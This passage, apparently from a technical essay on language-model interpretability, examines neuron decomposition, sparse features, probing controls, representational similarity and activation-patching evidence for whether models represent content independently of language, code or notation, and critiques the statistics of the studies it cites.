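DUNE, the method that Bağcı and colleagues propose, separates a unit's roles without any reconstruction error. It finds the examples that activate a unit most and groups them by which units in the previous layer caused the activation. It then divides the incoming weights $w_j$ among subunits, one for each group $c$:

$$a = \sum_j w_j q_j = \sum_c \sum_j w_j^{(c)} q_j, \qquad \sum_c w_j^{(c)} = w_j$$

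Here $q_j$ is the activation of unit $j$ in the previous layer, and any bias is divided the same way. The subunits add up to the original activation, so the model's output doesn't change.

A unit in Gemma 3 270M that the paper calls neuron 543 responds to a formula for the limit of a logarithm, prose about a chicken restaurant and prose about someone on a no-fly list. An automatic description, "mathematical limits and infinity", scored 0.93 out of 1 even though it fits only the formula. DUNE split the unit into 24 subunits. The six with published descriptions respond to mathematical notation, class definitions in code, sports statistics, measurements, copyright notices and sounds of distress. So a unit that seemed to span prose and notation contains parts more specific to one or the other.

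The subunits are not clearly purer than SAE features, though. The table shows results for the same layer. The description score measures how well a written description predicts when a unit is active. In the intruder test, a language model has to pick out the one passage in five that doesn't activate the unit, so guessing would score about 20%.

| Units | Description score | Intruder test | Variance reproduced |
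|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 62.1% | 20.3% | 100% |
| DUNE subunits | 75.9% | 20.8% | 100% |
| BatchTopK SAE | 80.7% | 27.8% | 94.3% |
| Sparsest published transcoder | 80.7% | 32.3% | 54.0% |

DUNE's intruder score rises to 38.3% when the test counts only activations above 75% of a subunit's maximum. The subunits are therefore easier to interpret when they are strongly active. Shabalin and Piotrowski found the same for neurons.

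These "neurons" are elements of the MLP block's output, which are probably less meaningful units than the neurons themselves. Unit 543 is therefore weak evidence that individual neurons combine notation with prose. The subunits explain why the unit was active, but later layers receive only their sum.

### A different answer or a finer one?

For natural languages, learned features mostly show a similar pattern to neurons, though they can separate it into narrower parts. Results from both suggest that the middle layers process languages in a more shared way and that the later layers are more language-specific. Verma and colleagues found that script affects both neurons and features. The number of features that count as form-specific depends on the training text, the sparsity penalty and the random initialization, as well as on the model.

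The best evidence for shared meaning comes from experiments that hold content fixed, which researchers can run on either features or neurons. Anthropic ran them on features for opposites, and Feucht and colleagues did something similar with 28 neurons for addition. Even those neurons have close counterparts among transcoder features. When Shabalin and Piotrowski removed the counterparts' contributions, accuracy on addition fell from 94.3% to 30.6%.

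There is much less evidence about whether features are shared across prose, code and notation, because these studies of shared features compare natural languages. An equivalent test would give a model the same inference in English, Python and logical notation, check that the SAE reconstructs all three about equally well, and see whether the same features are active in each.

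## What do probes and subspaces show that neuron counts do not?

An entropy score describes one neuron at a time, but a model can spread information about a text over many neurons, none of which stands out individually. Probes and subspaces can detect this information because they combine many activations. They also allow a more direct test of form-invariance.

### Probes on a few neurons

A probe on a whole layer can show that the layer carries information about a text's language, but not how many neurons carry it. Gurnee and colleagues therefore limited each probe to at most $k$ neurons and varied $k$ from 256 down to 1. With $k = 1$, the probe is a threshold on one neuron's activation. They tested for properties including the language of European Parliament documents and the programming language of source files.

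One neuron was enough for some of these properties. One neuron in the billion-parameter Pythia model is active on the word "return" in Go code, but not in other programming languages that use the same keyword, so it responds to the context as well as the token. The importance of such a neuron depends on the model's size. Setting one French neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, but by only 0.2% in the largest, which has about 524,000.

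A probe's errors also help show what a neuron responds to. If a neuron is active on nearly all French text but also on much other text, it may respond to something broader than French. If it is active only on French but is inactive on most French tokens, it may respond to something narrower, such as French nouns. Many of the code neurons were inactive in comments, and the French neuron was active on French names in text written in other languages.

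Superposition is only one possible reason why several neurons together predict a property well when one alone predicts it poorly. The neurons may instead each represent something narrower. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons for particular sports that together could identify athletes. Similarly, a model might recognise code with separate neurons for Python, Go and Java.

### When the probe does the work

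Researchers often rank units by how much a probe relies on them, then test the ranking by giving the same probe only the top units. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, showed that this test does not separate the quality of the ranking from the quality of the probe. They tested two kinds of probe with several rankings of the 768 hidden-state coordinates in multilingual BERT, using grammatical properties such as tense and gender. In some cases, one probe did better with a random or reversed ranking than the other did with its own best ranking.

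A model may also not use the information that a probe finds. To test this, Antverg and Belinkov shifted the highest-ranked coordinates from their average for one gender towards their average for the other, then counted how often the model predicted a different form of the same word. For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting 50 coordinates changed the form 37% of the time, while setting 50 to zero never did. The ranking that was most effective at changing the form used only the difference between the two averages, without a probe, but it was usually not the best ranking for probing.

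A flexible probe can also memorise its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by giving each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, the same one wherever the word occurs. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them word by word. The difference between its accuracy on the real task and on this control task is its selectivity. They tested probes on ELMo, an early network for representing words in context:

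| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random ones | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The hidden layer improved accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points but made the probe much better at memorising. Selectivity is an imperfect measure, though, because a representation can also help with the control task by encoding which word it represents (*Probing via Prompting*, 2022).

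A control is most useful when it matches the shortcut that a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained control probes on random labels that depended only on a token's position in a chain of reasoning, because position was the possible shortcut. In studies of reasoning, the shortcut is often the dataset. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, trained a probe to distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive problems in Qwen3-14B, and it reached 100% accuracy. But each kind of problem came from a different dataset, so the probe might have been detecting the dataset.

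Sahoo and colleagues then subtracted everything that the dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the response could linearly predict about the activations. The probe's accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to chance, and they conclude that it had detected only format. However, each kind of reasoning had its own dataset, so subtracting the effect of the dataset also removes the average difference between the kinds of reasoning, whatever its cause. The experiment shows that the original probe was weak evidence for separate kinds of reasoning, but it can't show that format explains everything the probe detected, which would require testing each kind of reasoning in each format.

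### Training on one form, testing on another

Yuan and Su's benchmark expresses each of 18 concepts in six forms. They trained a linear probe to identify the concept from activations in one form, then tested it on another. At the best layer, accuracy averaged over pairs of forms was 32.7% in GPT-2 XL, 52.8% in Qwen2.5-3B, 53.9% in Llama-3.1-8B, 59.8% in Qwen2.5-7B and 60.3% in Mistral-7B. Random guessing would give 5.6%.

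This is better evidence of shared content than any count of high-entropy coordinates, because entropy doesn't depend on which concept a text expresses. Similarity between natural languages can't fully explain the result. Only three of the 15 pairs of forms consist of two natural languages, and even if Mistral scored 100% on those, it would average about 50% on the other 12.

But the average doesn't show that Python shares anything with the other forms. Five of the 15 pairs include Python. If Mistral were at chance on all five, an average of 88% on the other ten would still give 60.3% overall. Separate results for each pair would settle this.

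The probe may also rely on details that have little to do with reasoning. For example, the numbers 47 and 7 presumably appear in every version of a problem about the remainder of 47 divided by 7, so a probe trained on the English version might identify the Python version by its numbers. To rule this out, a researcher could train the probe on two examples of each concept in English and test it on the third in Python.

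### Comparing whole activation vectors

Yuan and Su used representational similarity analysis (RSA), which doesn't involve training a classifier. They measured the distance between the activation vectors for each of 52,326 pairs of texts, then calculated the rank correlation between these distances and a list with a 0 for each pair with the same concept and a 1 for every other pair. The correlation is high if texts with the same concept tend to be closer together than texts with different concepts. Yuan and Su did the same for form.

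The highest correlations were 0.10 to 0.20 for concept and 0.43 to 0.53 for form. These numbers are hard to compare directly, because the largest possible correlation depends on how many pairs share a label. If $q$ is the share of such pairs, and $A$ is the probability that a random pair with the same label is closer than a random pair with different labels, the correlation is

$$\rho = \sqrt{3q(1-q)}\,(2A - 1)$$

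About 5.3% of pairs share a concept and 16.4% share a form, so the largest possible correlations are 0.39 for concept and 0.64 for form. Solving for $A$ gives numbers that are easier to interpret, where 50% would mean no relationship:

| Model | Concept correlation | Same-concept pair is closer | Form correlation | Same-form pair is closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.100 | 63% | 0.430 | 84% |
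| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.126 | 66% | 0.501 | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.150 | 69% | 0.485 | 88% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.200 | 76% | 0.529 | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.165 | 71% | 0.525 | 91% |

Form still has the stronger influence, but by less than the raw correlations suggest.

*Shaping Schema via Language Representation as the Next Frontier* (2026) found an even larger effect of format. It gave Qwen3-32B the same logic-circuit problems in 15 formats and attributed 96.8% of the variance in the model's last layer to format and 3.2% to content. These shares depend on the texts, since logic-circuit problems probably differ less from one another than modus ponens does from mental rotation. The last layer is also where format should matter most, because the model is about to choose a token in that format.

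Yuan and Su also used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the pattern of similarities among texts in one form with the pattern among the same texts in another. CKA peaked at 0.75 to 0.87 between natural languages and at 0.76 to 0.83 between prose, code and notation. It is hard to tell whether these values show strong agreement without knowing the CKA for shuffled texts, because CKA is naturally high when vectors have many more dimensions than there are texts. Two unrelated sets of 54 random vectors with 4,096 dimensions would score about 0.99. Real activations vary along fewer directions, so their chance level is lower.

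### A direction that ignores form

Even if form dominates the activation vectors, content may still occupy a small, separate subspace. Suppose two neurons respond to concepts A and B with the following invented values.

| | A in prose | B in prose | A in code | B in code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Neuron 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Sum | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |

Neuron 1 responds more strongly to prose and neuron 2 to code. Each has an effective number of forms of about 1.5 out of two, so neither is form-invariant. But their activations sum to 5 for concept A and 3 for concept B in both forms, because the effects of form cancel out. A later layer that adds the two activations can therefore distinguish the concepts in either form, even though a study that counted form-invariant neurons would find none.

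Yuan and Su's method for finding such directions begins by averaging each concept over all its forms. In the example, concept A averages (2.5, 2.5) and concept B averages (1.5, 1.5). The averages differ along the direction (1, 1), which is the sum of the two neurons. This works because averaging removes the effect of form. If $h_{cf}$ is the activation vector for concept $c$ in form $f$, the variance split from earlier applies to it too:

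$$h_{cf} = m + b_c + u_f + g_{cf}, \qquad \frac{1}{6}\sum_f h_{cf} = m + b_c$$

The form effects $u_f$ and the interactions $g_{cf}$ each average to zero over the six forms, so the 18 averages differ only in the concept effect $b_c$. Yuan and Su then use principal component analysis to find the directions along which the averages vary most, and keep the first ten, which capture 85% to 87% of the variation between the averages. Ten directions can capture this much partly because the benchmark has only 18 concepts, and 18 averages can vary in at most 17 dimensions. A benchmark with hundreds of concepts might require many more directions.

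Within this subspace, the concept correlation rises to between 0.317 and 0.368, meaning a same-concept pair is closer 91% to 98% of the time. The form correlation falls to between 0.008 and 0.118. But Yuan and Su chose and tested the directions on the same texts, which can create clusters where none exist. Suppose the 324 texts were random vectors of 4,096 numbers with arbitrary concept labels. Each text would still lie about 15 standard deviations out along the direction of its own group's average, because it makes up one eighteenth of that average. The effect is smaller in real activations, which vary along fewer directions.

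Yuan and Su's test on held-out concepts avoids this problem. They found the subspace using only some of the concepts and calculated the correlation for the others. The table shows their results converted to the probability that a same-concept pair is closer, assuming they used all 18 texts for each held-out concept.

| Model | Full vectors | 3 concepts held out | 6 held out | 9 held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
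| GPT-2 XL | 63% | 74% | 78% | 76% |
| Mistral-7B | 76% | 76% | 80% | 81% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71% | 75% | 79% | 79% |

The subspace helps separate concepts that were not used to choose it, but the improvement is much smaller than the original texts suggested.

They also trained probes on the held-out concepts and compared the results with a chance level of 5.6%, which is correct if the probe chooses among all 18 concepts. If it chooses only among the held-out ones, chance is 33.3% for three concepts, 16.7% for six and 11.1% for nine. The paper doesn't specify which set the probe chose from. The difference matters most with three held-out concepts, where the probes scored 38% to 45%. With nine, they scored 29% to 36%, well above chance either way.

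Yuan and Su also report that the subspaces of different models match closely, with average canonical correlations of 0.79 to 0.92. But they chose each subspace to separate the same 18 concepts. If every text lay exactly on its concept's average, two random sets of ten directions among the 17 possible ones would already correlate at about 0.7 on average. The models do seem to agree more than that, but the raw correlations make the agreement look stronger than it is.

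### Does the patch transfer any content?

To test whether the model uses these directions, Yuan and Su patched them between forms. They ran the model on a concept in one form (the source) and in another form (the target), then replaced only the part of the target's last-token vector that lies in the subspace:

$$h_{\mathrm{patched}} = h_{\mathrm{tgt}} + B^{\top}B\,(h_{\mathrm{src}} - h_{\mathrm{tgt}})$$

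The rows of $B$ are the ten directions. The score is the share of the model's ten most probable next tokens that stay the same after patching.

| Model | Concept subspace | Its 95% interval | Ten ordinary principal components | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 90.4% | 82–89% | 64.5% | 47.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 92.2% | 87–90% | 59.5% | 43.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.3% | 87–90% | 63.2% | 47.8% |
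| Mistral-7B | 95.5% | 91–94% | 74.0% | 55.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 89–92% | 64.1% | 46.5% |

Yuan and Su take this as evidence that the subspace is causally sufficient for reasoning across forms. However, a patch that did nothing would score 100%, and patching ten random directions scored about 99%. A high score shows that the patch did little damage, not that it transferred anything.

The concept subspace is especially likely to score high because the source and target express the same concept. In the two-neuron example, concept A is (4, 1) in prose and (1, 4) in code. The difference, (3, −3), has no component along (1, 1), so patching along (1, 1) changes nothing, and the output stays the same whether or not the model uses that direction. Ordinary principal components mostly capture differences between forms, so patching them makes a much larger change.

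Yuan and Su acknowledge that the random patch does almost nothing, but argue that the concept subspace is different because removing it affects the output. Its removal changed predictions by a KL divergence of 0.43 in GPT-2 XL and 0.05 to 0.14 in the other models, compared with 0.70 to 2.02 for removing five form directions. The models may therefore make some use of the subspace. But removal sets a component to zero, while patching may replace it with nearly the same value, so a removal test can't show that the patch had any effect.

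Another problem is that all five scores lie above their own intervals. Yuan and Su's code calculates an interval by resampling the concepts and averaging, so the original average should normally fall near the middle. The scores and intervals probably come from different layers, pairs of forms or runs. The differences between methods are large enough that the mismatch hardly affects their order, but it makes the exact percentages less reliable.

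A better test would use different concepts for the source and target. In the example, patching A in prose, (4, 1), into B in code, (0, 3), adds (1, 1) and gives (1, 4), which is A in code. If the model then continued the program as if it were about A, the patch would have transferred the concept without changing the form.

The score should also measure movement towards the source. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) did this by counting how many of the top ten tokens matched the source's predictions after patching between contexts. For words whose meanings have drifted over time, the overlap in GPT-2 Small rose from 34–41% in the early layers to 94–97% in the late ones. But this measure isn't enough when researchers copy a whole late-layer vector, since that vector contains the source's next token as well as its meaning.

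### Subspaces chosen for their effects

A large change in the output can also mislead, especially when researchers choose the subspace to produce that change. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced one method for choosing a subspace this way, distributed alignment search, which Feucht and colleagues later used to locate addition.

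*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how patching such a subspace can create an effect that the model doesn't normally produce. Suppose the activation along one direction differs between two inputs but has no effect on the output, while the activation along a second direction affects the output but is zero on both inputs. If the two activations are (2, 0) for the source and (0, 0) for the target, patching along the diagonal between the two directions gives (1, 1). The patch can then change the output through the second direction, which was inactive in both original runs.

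Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, suggest comparing every learned patch with a patch of the whole vector. They prove that the effects of a vector's perpendicular parts add up approximately to the effect of the whole. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching one learned direction just before the output moved the answer about a movie review three times as far as patching the whole vector did. The rest of the vector must therefore push the answer back by about twice the whole effect. Changing the training objective to match the whole-vector effect removed most of these excesses.

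Yuan and Su's subspace doesn't have this bias, because principal component analysis doesn't use the output. Feucht and colleagues used a learned subspace, but as separate evidence they also found that setting 28 specific neurons to zero damaged addition.

### Is code really different from mathematics?

When Yuan and Su replaced the whole last-token vector instead of a subspace, the results depended heavily on the pair of forms. These are the ranges over the five models, averaged over layers:

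| Source and target | Top-ten tokens preserved |
|---|---|
| English to notation | 65–73% |
| English to Chinese | 27–50% |
| English to Python | 16–22% |
| Python to notation | 14–35% |

They conclude that the main divide is between declarative forms, which state facts, and procedural forms, which give instructions. But that wouldn't explain why patching English into Chinese preserves much less than patching English into notation, since the English and Chinese prose are both declarative and are translations of each other.

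A simpler explanation is that the score reflects which tokens are likely to come next. It compares the patched output with what the model would normally write after the target text. Replacing the whole vector after the last layer makes the model predict exactly what it would predict after the source text, so the score there depends only on how similar the model's next-token predictions for the two texts already are. In the modus ponens example, a new line might follow both the English and the notation, while Chinese text is mostly followed by Chinese tokens, and a finished Python function by more code.

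Yuan and Su could check this by comparing the top ten tokens after each pair of texts without patching. If English and notation already share far more of them than English and Python do, the gap would reflect how the texts end at least as much as how the model represents reasoning. The comparison would be fairer if all the texts ended in the same way, such as with a question whose answer is a number.

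### Moving a concept between languages

For natural languages, researchers have already run the kind of test in which the source and target concepts differ. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, gave Llama 2 7B prompts to translate single words. In one experiment, the source prompt asked for "book" to be translated from German into Italian, and the target prompt asked for "lemon" to be translated from French into Chinese. They copied the last token's vector from the source run into the target run, one layer at a time:

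| Layers patched | Most probable answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian |

The model seems to determine the output language before the concept, at least at this position. In the middle rows, the patch changed the language but not the concept.

Dumas and colleagues changed the concept without changing the language by patching the last token of the word to be translated, in one layer and all later ones. When the patch started at any layer up to 15, the most probable answer was "book" in Chinese. A patch with no effect would have left the answer as "lemon" in Chinese, and one that copied the source's finished answer would have produced "book" in Italian, so the result is much stronger evidence of transfer than an unchanged output is.

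This could still happen if the model stored "German book" and translated it into Chinese with machinery for that particular pair of languages. So Dumas and colleagues averaged the vectors for one concept over five source prompts with different pairs of languages. If a vector is the sum of a concept part $z_C$ and a language part $z_\ell$, then

$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}(z_C + z_{\ell_i}) = z_C + \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} z_{\ell_i}$$

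The average keeps the concept part intact and blurs the language part. If concept and language were inseparable, averaging should produce a confused mixture, but the averaged vector made the correct Chinese word more probable than a vector from a single prompt did. Averaging over different prompts in the same pair of languages gave no improvement, so the gain didn't come simply from reducing noise. The researchers found the same pattern in several other models, including Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B.

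Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *When Meanings Meet* with 398 nouns and 26 training checkpoints of EuroLLM-1.7B. Patching an averaged concept usually produced the right word at least as often as an ordinary translation prompt did, even early in training. But when they checked the outputs by hand, some of the gains weren't better translation. For example, the French word "avocat" can mean a lawyer or an avocado. Without patching, the model chose "avocado". Patching in the average over other languages, which have different words for the two meanings, changed its answer to "attorney", which the test counted as correct.

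Both studies patched whole vectors, so they don't show which neurons carry the concept. They also used simple words in natural languages. A version for code could average the vectors for "greatest common divisor" from several natural languages and patch the result into a Python prompt about set intersection.

### Shared content may not drive the answer

Even when a model has a format-invariant representation, it may rely more on a format-specific one. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, studied seven relations, such as antonyms and plurals, in four Llama and Qwen models. They presented each relation as open-ended questions in English and in another language, and as multiple-choice questions in English. They ranked attention heads by how much patching a head's output helped the model answer correctly, and separately by how consistently its output grouped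 prompts by relation regardless of format, as measured by representational similarity analysis (RSA). The top 20 heads in the two rankings had at most four in common in any model, and at most one in three of the four models.

They then summed the outputs of each kind of head on antonym prompts and used each sum to steer Llama 3.1 70B. The model had to complete a prompt about the word "salty" that mixed examples of antonyms and of translation into French. The table shows the token whose probability rose most.

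| Format of the antonym prompts | Heads chosen by effect | Heads chosen by consistency |
|---|---|---|
| English, open-ended | "sweet" (+56 points) | "sweet" (+49) |
| French, open-ended | "su", the start of "sucré" (+31) | "sweet" (+54) |
| English, multiple choice | an opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

The heads with the largest effects carried both the format and the relation. The consistent heads carried mainly the relation, but they had almost no effect when the prompt contained no examples of it. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that these heads may detect a relation that other heads then apply, or may be a backup that the model doesn't normally need. They didn't study MLP neurons, but if those split similarly, the most form-invariant neurons would not necessarily have the most effect on the model's answers.
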